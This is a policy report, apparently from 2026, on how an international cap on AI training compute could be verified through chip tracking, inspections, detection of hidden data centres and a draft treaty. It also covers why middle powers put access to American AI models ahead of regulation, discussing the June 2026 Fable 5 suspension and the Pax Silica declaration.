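*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four specify a computing cap, one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would exceed the lowest cap in under two weeks but would need 32 years to exceed the highest.

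### Where are the chips?

Inspectors could start from a registry that assigns every advanced chip a serial number and records its owners until the chip is destroyed. This would be easier for chips than for most products because a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could track new chips reliably, and could halt production if tracking failed. States would also need inspectors in China, where a domestic chip industry is growing.

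Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 sites of 10,000 chips. Inspectors also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI has located sites that hold only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. Some of the missing chips are probably in China, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s there.

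A server at a known place could help to confirm a chip's location by sending it a coded message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Timings from several servers can narrow down the location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the owners of existing chips would have to install new software, and a government with a secret project would not install it.

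*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues for testing verification methods on exported chips before a treaty depends on them. One of its newer ideas is to ask buyers at short notice to return certain chips, which a buyer who has secretly resold them can't do. Testing on exports would give inspectors useful practice, but it would be weaker evidence that the methods work between rivals, because an American exporter can stop supplying a buyer who refuses, while nobody outside China can cut off the supply of chips made there.

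### What are the chips running?

At a declared data centre, inspectors would need to distinguish training a new model, which the cap limits, from running an existing one, which it allows. Training leaves traces in a site's electricity use and in the traffic between its chips. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reports that software has recognised AI training from such data with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That result applies to cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to deceive it.

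To enforce a cap, the inspector also needs to know how much computing went into the training. Under one proposal, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and records the data used between copies. The inspector picks an interval, repeats that part of the training and compares the result with the next copy. A small sample can be enough. If a developer has falsified 5% of the intervals, an inspector who repeats 60 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. But researchers have not yet proved these methods secure or made them work on the largest training runs.

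A counter on the chip would give the total more directly. H100s already count their operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, not to withstand tampering by the owner. One proposed design would put about 10,000 security circuits on each chip, using less than 1% of its area. The chip would stop working once it had used up a licensed allowance of computing. Another design would enclose the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that supervises it. Nobody has built and tested either design. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

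In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 methods. The table lists those that matter most for a cap on training. "Prototype stage" means a method needs engineering work but no basic research.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | What a site contains | Ready |
| Power monitoring | That a site uses a lot of electricity | Ready, but cannot identify AI training by itself |
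| Software that recognises training | What kind of work the chips are doing | Ready where operators cooperate |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Prototype stage |
| Location check by reply time | Roughly where a chip is | Prototype stage |
| Repeating samples of a training run | Whether the developer described the run honestly | Design |
| Tamper-resistant counter on the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Design |
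| Chips that need several governments' approval to train | That no large run starts without consent | Concept |

Ansari concludes that the verification methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. They might take six to eight years to be ready, and by then chip manufacturing may have spread to too many places for a few governments to impose new chip designs. Ansari estimates that this would happen in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones.

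This fairly describes the methods built into chips. But Ansari also rates inspections, power monitoring and registries as well suited to a treaty, and those are ready or nearly ready. They are more intrusive, though. Until better hardware exists, inspectors would have to stay in the building. They could also insist on slow connections between chips, which are good enough for running models but not for training large ones. If doubts remained, they could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. A treaty could start without better chips, though they would make it cheaper and easier to accept.

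### Could a government hide a data centre?

Monitoring declared sites achieves little if a government can train models elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size has large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips the equipment looks much like a hospital's, and at 100 chips nothing distinctive is visible from outside.

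The 10 MW figure comes from a single 2025 analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test shows detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest site that could be found. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

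Electricity records would help inspectors choose which sites to visit by showing unexplained demand for power. But a steady demand of 10 MW is not rare. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use that much, and so do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines.

They might also hear about a site from someone who works there. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests rewards for reporting secret AI projects too, with asylum for informants and their families. Such a scheme would probably work less well in China, where reporting a military project would be more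 dangerous and an engineer would have fewer people to tell.

A small hidden site could break a low cap quickly without gaining a real advantage. With 1,000 chips, it could exceed 10^24 operations in 12 days, but by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more compute than that. A real advantage would require much more compute, and the site would need 32 years to reach 10^27 operations. A low cap therefore leaves a safety margin, and inspectors can miss some small sites as long as they find the large ones. A secret site with 100,000 chips could reach 10^27 operations in four months. The earlier models of cooperation suggest that a government might risk cheating if it expected detection to take longer than four months.

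### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. In November 2025 they published a full draft treaty to prevent this. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models.

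Each country would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared data centre within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would update their lists of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

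The United States and China would form the treaty's Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for an inspection, and if the Council approved, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision. But the consensus rule would let the United States and China each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, a suspected country has no right to refuse an inspection.

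This is a serious weakness in a treaty meant mainly to reassure those two countries about each other. Each would still have its own intelligence services, as well as inspectors at the other's declared sites. A veto would look suspicious, but a government might also use one to protect an unrelated military secret, so the other side could not treat it as proof of cheating.

A country accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could act alone to sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. Members could do the same to a country outside the treaty. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

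This promise seems unlikely to survive an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse. Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force to stop dangerous weapons programmes, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and that a written threat deters better and is easier to limit. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons. If either country broke the agreement, the more believable penalty is that the other would start training again too.

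Another objection is that the draft treaty lets countries keep their chips. A government that expelled the inspectors could start a banned training run on 100,000 chips the same day. If countries destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft allows countries to keep the chips because they are useful for running existing models, and it relies on monitoring and the threat of force to prevent a sudden breach.

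The draft also gives governments new powers to monitor data centres and track researchers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues respond that the current race is a greater danger to freedom because it could leave a few people in control of superintelligence. That is a good answer for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others would be accepting the surveillance for little benefit.

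Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until AI is more obviously dangerous, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model and because chips become harder to track as they spread. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they outline stages that could lead to the treaty, beginning with joint declarations and shared information. One early step is a secure channel between American and Chinese officials, much like the one the two governments promised in September 2026.

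### How much would inspectors learn?

An inspector who can confirm how a developer trained a model may also learn how to copy it. The draft treaty would require developers to show inspectors all the code and data for each monitored run. American and Chinese companies would have to show some of their most valuable secrets to officials from the other country, and military data centres are even more sensitive.

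To check a cap, however, inspectors need to know only whether each run went over the limit. Several designs try to establish this while revealing as little else as possible. The simplest restrict what inspectors can take away. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would examine code and data on site or through a secure system, with a log of what they looked at. They could not remove any files, though they could still remember what they saw.

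Inspectors could also stay outside. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories without going in. They could weigh vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly measure electricity, heat and network traffic from the perimeter. The operator would reveal much less, but these measurements alone would probably not be enough to confirm compliance with a cap.

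A third approach gives the sensitive work to a machine. Scher describes AI systems that would read a company's code and report only possible violations. Alternatively, inspectors could repeat samples of a training run on a neutral computer that both countries had examined. The company would have to trust that the equipment leaked nothing, and the inspectors that it had been given the real code.

Ansari thinks that there will always be some trade-off between privacy and verification, but that the equipment need not be perfect. Inspectors put seals on nuclear material even though a determined government could break them, because a broken seal is evidence of tampering. AI chips could work similarly if tampering left marks that inspectors could find later. Hardware that lets outsiders switch off a country's chips is likely to meet more resistance, since it would give outsiders power over the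 country's economy as well as information about it.

Chinese and Western researchers are now studying these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks, though the paper does not commit either government.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is an example of a ban without verification. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to check that they comply. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

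The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it existed in 1992.

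Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a system of inspections in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. People now raise the same two objections to inspecting AI.

The Convention still has some value. It gives governments a common standard for condemning biological weapons, and most members appear to comply. But many members had little use for such weapons. The United States had given up its own in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it saw limited military value in them. An unverified ban is much less likely to restrain governments that badly want what it forbids, and the United States and China both seem to want frontier AI badly.

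Training a frontier model is easier to observe than growing bacteria, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and megawatts of power. Training will become harder to observe if developers learn to do it with fewer chips.

### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. The secret site with 1,000 chips could then train it in 12 days instead of 32 years. Small hidden sites, which a treaty could tolerate at first, would become a serious threat. A cap on training compute also does not cover improvements from giving a finished model more time to work on each problem.

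The draft treaty bans some AI research for this reason, but a research ban is harder to verify than a cap. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, including interviews, embedded auditors and code reviews. Several rely on the small number of people who can advance frontier AI, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Another relies on inspectors at large data centres, who might notice an unfamiliar training method. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want a large data centre to test or use its discoveries.

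A ban would probably slow research even if some people broke it, because most scientists do not want to go to prison. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the thousandfold saving in compute would take about 63 years instead of six. But AI systems already do part of this research, and Scher expects their share to grow substantially within several years. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but very few scientists, leaving fewer people who could be interviewed or might reveal it.

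### Rules about other things

Counting chips helps to verify only some rules. Checking that humans take part in military decisions, for example, would mean inspecting the software in a rival's weapons, and the rival could replace that software after the inspector left. A duty to report AI accidents is somewhat easier to check, at least when an accident affects other countries.

A ban on publishing the weights of very capable models would be the easiest of these rules to verify. Publication is visible to everyone, and any government could download the model and test whether it was capable enough to fall under the ban.

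## Why do middle powers seek access to AI before rules for it, and could they act together?

Inspecting data centres for forbidden training runs mainly concerns the United States and China, since few other countries have frontier models. Most governments depend on AI that companies build in other countries. Many worry more about losing access to it than about the harm it might do, so they are reluctant to support rules that their suppliers oppose.

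### How dependence discourages regulation

When a German bank uses a leading American model, it sends its questions to an American developer. The answers usually come from data centres that Amazon, Microsoft or Google runs, on chips that Nvidia or one of those companies designed. The US government has power over all these companies. It can refuse to license chips for export, and in June 2026 it claimed the power to stop foreigners using a model. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can make American companies hand over data they store abroad. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) reports growing concern about this law, even among allies. China's rules on access to data cause similar concern.

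In an essay on importing AI, Leicht distinguishes three risks for a customer country: a supplier may raise its prices, ration access when computing power runs short, or cut the country off. Being able to switch suppliers protects against high prices. Rationing is harder to guard against, because a government can't stockpile AI as it can oil. Leicht calls a cut-off a "nuclear option", since it would ruin the exporter's credibility for a long time. But he thinks a country that tried to remove the risk completely, by running its whole economy on its own models, would go broke.

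Fear of losing access to AI discourages middle powers from regulating it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values access to American models at 100 and a safety rule at only 3, because one country's law does little about a model that a company trains in California. If the government sees a 5% chance that the rule will lead to a cut-off, the expected loss is 5, so it doesn't adopt the rule. Now suppose ten such countries adopt the rule together. Cutting off all ten would cost American companies much more, so each government might put the risk at 2%. The expected loss falls to 2, and the rule becomes worth having. A real government could likewise want a joint rule and still refuse to go first.

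American policy gives governments some reason to think this way. The administration has a programme to promote exports of American AI packages with loans and diplomatic support. That support may include "dissuading burdensome foreign regulation", according to *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

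A supplier has less power over a country that can manage with slightly worse models. Leicht thinks countries often can't, because attackers will have near-frontier models and a bank or power company that defends itself with weaker ones will lose. But ORF Middle East, a think tank, says cheap Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most office work. A government could therefore depend on American companies for cyber defence and little else.

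### The June 2026 suspension

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The White House blocked the company's proposal to extend access to 120. ORF Middle East reports that no company outside the United States had publicly gained access. Germany's central bank called for European access. India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the country's central bank and payments agency, and a Singaporean minister told parliament not to assume that Singapore would always have early access to frontier models. The Swiss financial regulator was unusual in warning that making such models widely available would itself be dangerous. Most of the others responded to the danger by wanting access themselves, or at least wanting to prepare for attackers who had it.

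Anthropic released two stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, soon afterwards. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

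The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find, though it had an interest in playing down the danger. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under-secretary for economic affairs, later said the administration was managing releases carefully so that friendly countries did not "get attacked or compromised in unintended ways", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

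The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal powers the department cited. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows the department to require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used either power to impose a worldwide ban that would cover, for example, an accountant in Canada.

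It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives answers to questions but never the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The department's best argument is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so it may claim the same power again. According to S&P Global, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler said that such letters do not necessarily go through the consultation with other departments that a licence requires.

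On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it could supply the model to American organisations that run critical infrastructure, while foreign operators had to wait. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models, and said it would begin restoring access the next day (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The suspension had lasted nearly three weeks. Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not the only company affected (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

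*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that the main reaction abroad was alarm that the United States had a "kill switch". Foreign governments could instead have concluded that frontier models had become dangerous enough to need common rules. But debates about AI sovereignty rarely deal with catastrophic risks, which many countries see as remote, according to the memo. It draws on a workshop of experts five days after the order, so it records informed first impressions rather than settled policy.

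Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected other countries to turn somewhat more to Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of the text processed each week had already risen from under 2% in October 2024 to over 45% in April 2026. Price may explain more of that rise than politics. ORF Middle East says one new DeepSeek model costs about a seventh as much as a comparable Anthropic product.

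### Four ways to depend less

Chatham House defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with its national interests. It thinks complete self-sufficiency is impossible even for the United States and China, and describes four more modest approaches for middle powers.

| Approach | Example | What it offers | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips | Other countries need what it sells | Technology changes, or a foreign company buys the firm, as Google bought Britain's DeepMind in 2014 |
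| Align with one superpower | The United Arab Emirates, which is hosting a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI | Early access to advanced models and chips | The superpower's priorities change |
| Share costs and rules with other countries | The EU, with joint supercomputers, research funds and the AI Act | Collective bargaining power | Members disagree, and still rely on American cloud services |
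| Hedge between suppliers | Japan, which combines American chips and cloud services with its own Japanese-language models | Freedom to switch | High costs, and suspicion from every supplier |

These approaches give governments different interests in an international agreement. The Emirates have tied themselves to one supplier and would find it hard to support a rule that Washington opposed. The Netherlands has more independence, but a cap on frontier training might reduce demand for ASML's machines. Countries that hedge need open-weight models to fall back on, so they would have reason to oppose a ban on publishing the weights of very capable models, even though it would be easy to verify. The EU has the best starting point for binding rules, since it already has a shared AI law and courts that can make its members apply it.

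Even the more ambitious projects leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers. Japan's Noetra project has attracted 44 investors and is developing models for robots and factories, but it plans to train those models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in 2025, and its chief AI strategist wants control of every layer, from chips to applications, but the country still joined the American-led group that Helberg runs.

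Chinese technology does not guarantee independence either. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. In August Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. Model weights that people have already downloaded would keep working but would gradually fall behind newer models.

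### Growth first

For many developing countries, the problem is having too little AI to regulate. The UN's advisory body on AI reported in 2024 that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country. Their governments want electricity, data centres and trained engineers. The Stanford memo suggests that when these governments do worry about AI, they worry that it will take informal jobs or reduce what their workers earn from foreign customers.

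Both superpowers have noticed that middle powers want access to AI. China has made training and technical help the priority of its new AI organisation in Shanghai. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, US official Michael Kratsios offered infrastructure finance through the World Bank and American development agencies, as well as Peace Corps-style volunteer experts, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

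Poorer countries would not necessarily oppose limits on frontier models. A cap on training would not restrict them directly, since nobody trains frontier models there, though it might delay better products. In February 2026, only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against a UN scientific panel on AI, which suggests that poorer countries will defy Washington when they risk little by doing so. They would probably support a treaty more readily if it came with money for data centres, much as poorer countries joined the ozone treaty once richer ones agreed to pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals.

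Britain and the EU have more to regulate, and both have become keener on growth. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023. The Labour party promised in 2024 to bind the developers of the most powerful models by law, but it has not passed that law since taking office. In January 2025 the Labour government published a plan for AI growth, which according to Chatham House prompted commitments of more than £14 billion in investment. A month later it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

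The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm from AI in February 2025. That November it proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. It also began raising money for large data centres, and in July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven of them, with up to €10 billion of public money.

American pressure is only part of the explanation. In September 2024, before Trump returned to office, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned the EU that it was falling behind economically, partly because of its regulations. The EU has not abandoned regulation, because the proposed delay left in place the Act's duties, which began in August 2025, for developers of the most capable models. These are the rules closest to what a treaty on frontier AI would contain.

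### Pax Silica

The Trump administration launched Pax Silica in late 2025 to build an AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models, that depends less on China. The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to little. They share a "vision", encourage joint projects and support cooperation in protecting sensitive technology. The most important sentence for countries worried about access commits signatories only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", without guaranteeing a minimum supply or notice before a cut-off.

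When India signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026, US official Helberg said "we say no to weaponised dependency", according to Central Chronicle's *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency*. He was presumably referring to China's control of critical minerals. Four months later, the US government switched off Fable 5 for users everywhere, including India.

According to Brookings, Pax Silica had 24 signatories by September, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Canada and Mexico have not joined. The EU joined on 25 June, after initial opposition from France. At the same meeting, Helberg announced that 35 countries had signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which says they "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". He said governments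 should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. The text is vaguer and also refers to "secure and trusted" AI, so a signatory could pass a strict law on dangerous models and say it had kept its commitment. But it would be hard to cite the statement in support of such a law.

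All these governments signed while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Some had probably decided to sign before 12 June, but the suspension did not deter them, and it may have persuaded a few that being a trusted partner had become more valuable. Their decision to sign is consistent with putting access before rules.

In August Reuters obtained a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries. According to the report in The Jerusalem Post, the draft says that a country that signs the Pax Silica Declaration cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations clash with American ones. Kazakhstan seems to have prompted the letter. In June Washington had celebrated the country, which has large reserves of critical minerals, as the first in Central Asia to join Pax Silica. A month later Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's organisation, and it was then the only country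 known to belong to both. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the government would send it or whether it might change first.

If Washington enforced that sentence, it would be asking countries to choose between blocs. The draft does not name China, and Brookings notes that "duplicative initiatives" could include a project that Europe, Japan and South Korea set up for themselves. A middle-power agreement on AI safety might also count if Washington decided that the expectations it set conflicted with American ones.

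In November some members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which covers sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Ten countries signed, according to the Press Trust of India in Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). That is fewer than half of Pax Silica's members. Some headlines give the number as eight or nine because they leave out the United States, or both the United States and India. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

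Access to AI can also be unpopular at home. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that, in the week of the signing, tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### What could middle powers bargain with?

American AI companies also need foreign suppliers. AI chips depend on ASML's lithography machines and on fast memory, and two of the three companies that make this memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Japanese and European companies supply wafers, optics, measuring equipment and materials. If the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan withheld their products together, nobody could build new AI chips in large numbers.

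But this kind of pressure works slowly, whereas the United States cut off Fable 5 in an evening. A ban on new lithography machines would leave chip factories with their existing machines and data centres with their existing chips. Refusing to repair the machines would hurt sooner, and so would halting memory supplies, because every new AI chip needs memory. The countries that imposed the ban would lose export income from the first day.

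They are also not free to act alone. American export rules already reach some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, and South Korea, Japan and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection. The Stanford memo adds that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, since customers would then look for other suppliers. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea to remind Washington that the United States also depends on them, but not to use these products to apply pressure, because doing so would invite a confrontation.

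Middle powers can also use access to their markets as leverage. A company that sells in the EU must follow EU law wherever it trains its models, and American technology companies have changed their behaviour before to keep access to European customers. But companies can also respond by leaving, and in 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. Leaving would be more expensive if a larger group of countries had the same rules.

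Some middle powers could host or mediate talks between rivals and draft a compromise, though they can't make either side want one. Leicht names Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and India as countries with negotiating experience that might offer neutral ground.

### Could they write the rules themselves?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known appeal for middle powers to act together. He argued that great powers had begun to use economic ties as weapons, and that a middle power negotiating alone with one of them would do so from weakness. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". This was mainly an argument for independence, and countries that cooperate to secure their own AI may have little interest in limiting anyone's AI.

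The Brookings proposal has the same emphasis. It would have Europe, Japan and South Korea pool money, computing power and industrial data, and buy AI from one another for hospitals, railways and electricity grids. Governments would make binding procurement commitments to give AI companies reliable customers. Brookings expects Washington to threaten chip supplies or security ties in response, and recommends stockpiling chips and using software that can move between suppliers. The plan would cost several hundred billion dollars, far more than European governments have found so far. It would not itself restrict frontier AI, but if it worked, these countries would have less to fear from being cut off and could regulate more easily.

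In 2025 a group of researchers including Alex Amadori and Andrea Miotti proposed a treaty to prevent superintelligence, which middle powers could begin without the United States or China. Members would give up dangerous AI research, restrict trade in what outsiders need to develop superintelligence, and press others to join as the coalition grew. The ozone treaty used similar trade measures, but its members could buy refrigerators from one another. A coalition that restricted AI trade with the United States would risk losing its main supplier at once. Few governments would accept that risk unless they thought superintelligence was near and would be disastrous.

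Leicht doubts that middle powers could lead even a milder effort. He argues that they care less about AI, and know less about it, than the governments they would be trying to restrain. The United States and China would also suspect that countries behind in AI were proposing a slowdown to gain time to catch up. He points to Britain's safety summits, which lost their focus once more governments took an interest and brought their own priorities.

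Britain is also the best counterexample to the claim that middle powers lack knowledge. Anthropic says that the UK's AI Security Institute and the American government helped test Fable's safeguards before release. An institute that can find faults in a frontier model has knowledge its developer needs, though few other middle powers have one. On leverage, Leicht himself advises middle powers, in his essay on imports, to use their control of supply bottlenecks "aggressively" and negotiate jointly to get access. The two positions are compatible, because persuading a company to sell a model takes less pressure than stopping it from training the next one.

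A coalition of middle powers that asks the leaders to pause while building its own models would deserve the suspicion that it is trying to catch up. It would be harder to accuse if its members promised not to train frontier models and let inspectors check. They would give up little by doing so, since hardly any of them could reach the frontier anyway.

Middle powers have made binding treaties without the great powers. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty made the weapons less acceptable and greatly reduced trade in them. But in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because they feared Russia, which had never joined. An AI treaty without the great powers could require its members to report accidents, test models before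 their governments buy them, or ban particular uses, but it could not stop a training run in the United States or China.

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, is trying to bring the great powers into an agreement on AI. On 30 November 2026 he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

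Choosing the G20 brings the United States and China into the negotiations with most of the larger middle powers. It also lets each of them weaken the text, because the group works by consensus and its statements are not binding. But in November 2025 the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg even though the United States had boycotted the summit and objected. They could do the same in 2027, but a compact on frontier AI without the United States would leave out most of the companies it was meant to cover.

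So far, Burnham's plan is closer to a declaration than a treaty. Its most useful part would be the disclosure of incidents, since the United States and China have already promised each other a channel for that and a wider group could agree on what to report. Britain could make the proposal more convincing by first requiring disclosure at home. But Burnham has indicated that international principles would come before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order protects British companies from being the only ones under the rules, but it also means Britain will ask other countries to accept obligations it has not yet tried itself.

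### Could access deals carry safety conditions?

Access and regulation conflict less than many governments seem to fear. The EU passed the world's most extensive AI law and later joined Pax Silica without repealing it. No government is known to have lost access to American models because it regulated them, although companies have withheld some products. The June suspension of Fable 5 was unrelated to foreign regulation, and countries with no AI law lost access at the same time as France.

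Access and rules could even support each other. The Stanford memo discusses a bargain in which the United States would guarantee a customer access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. Nuclear trade provides a precedent. Since 1978, American law has generally required countries without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities before they can buy American reactors or fuel.

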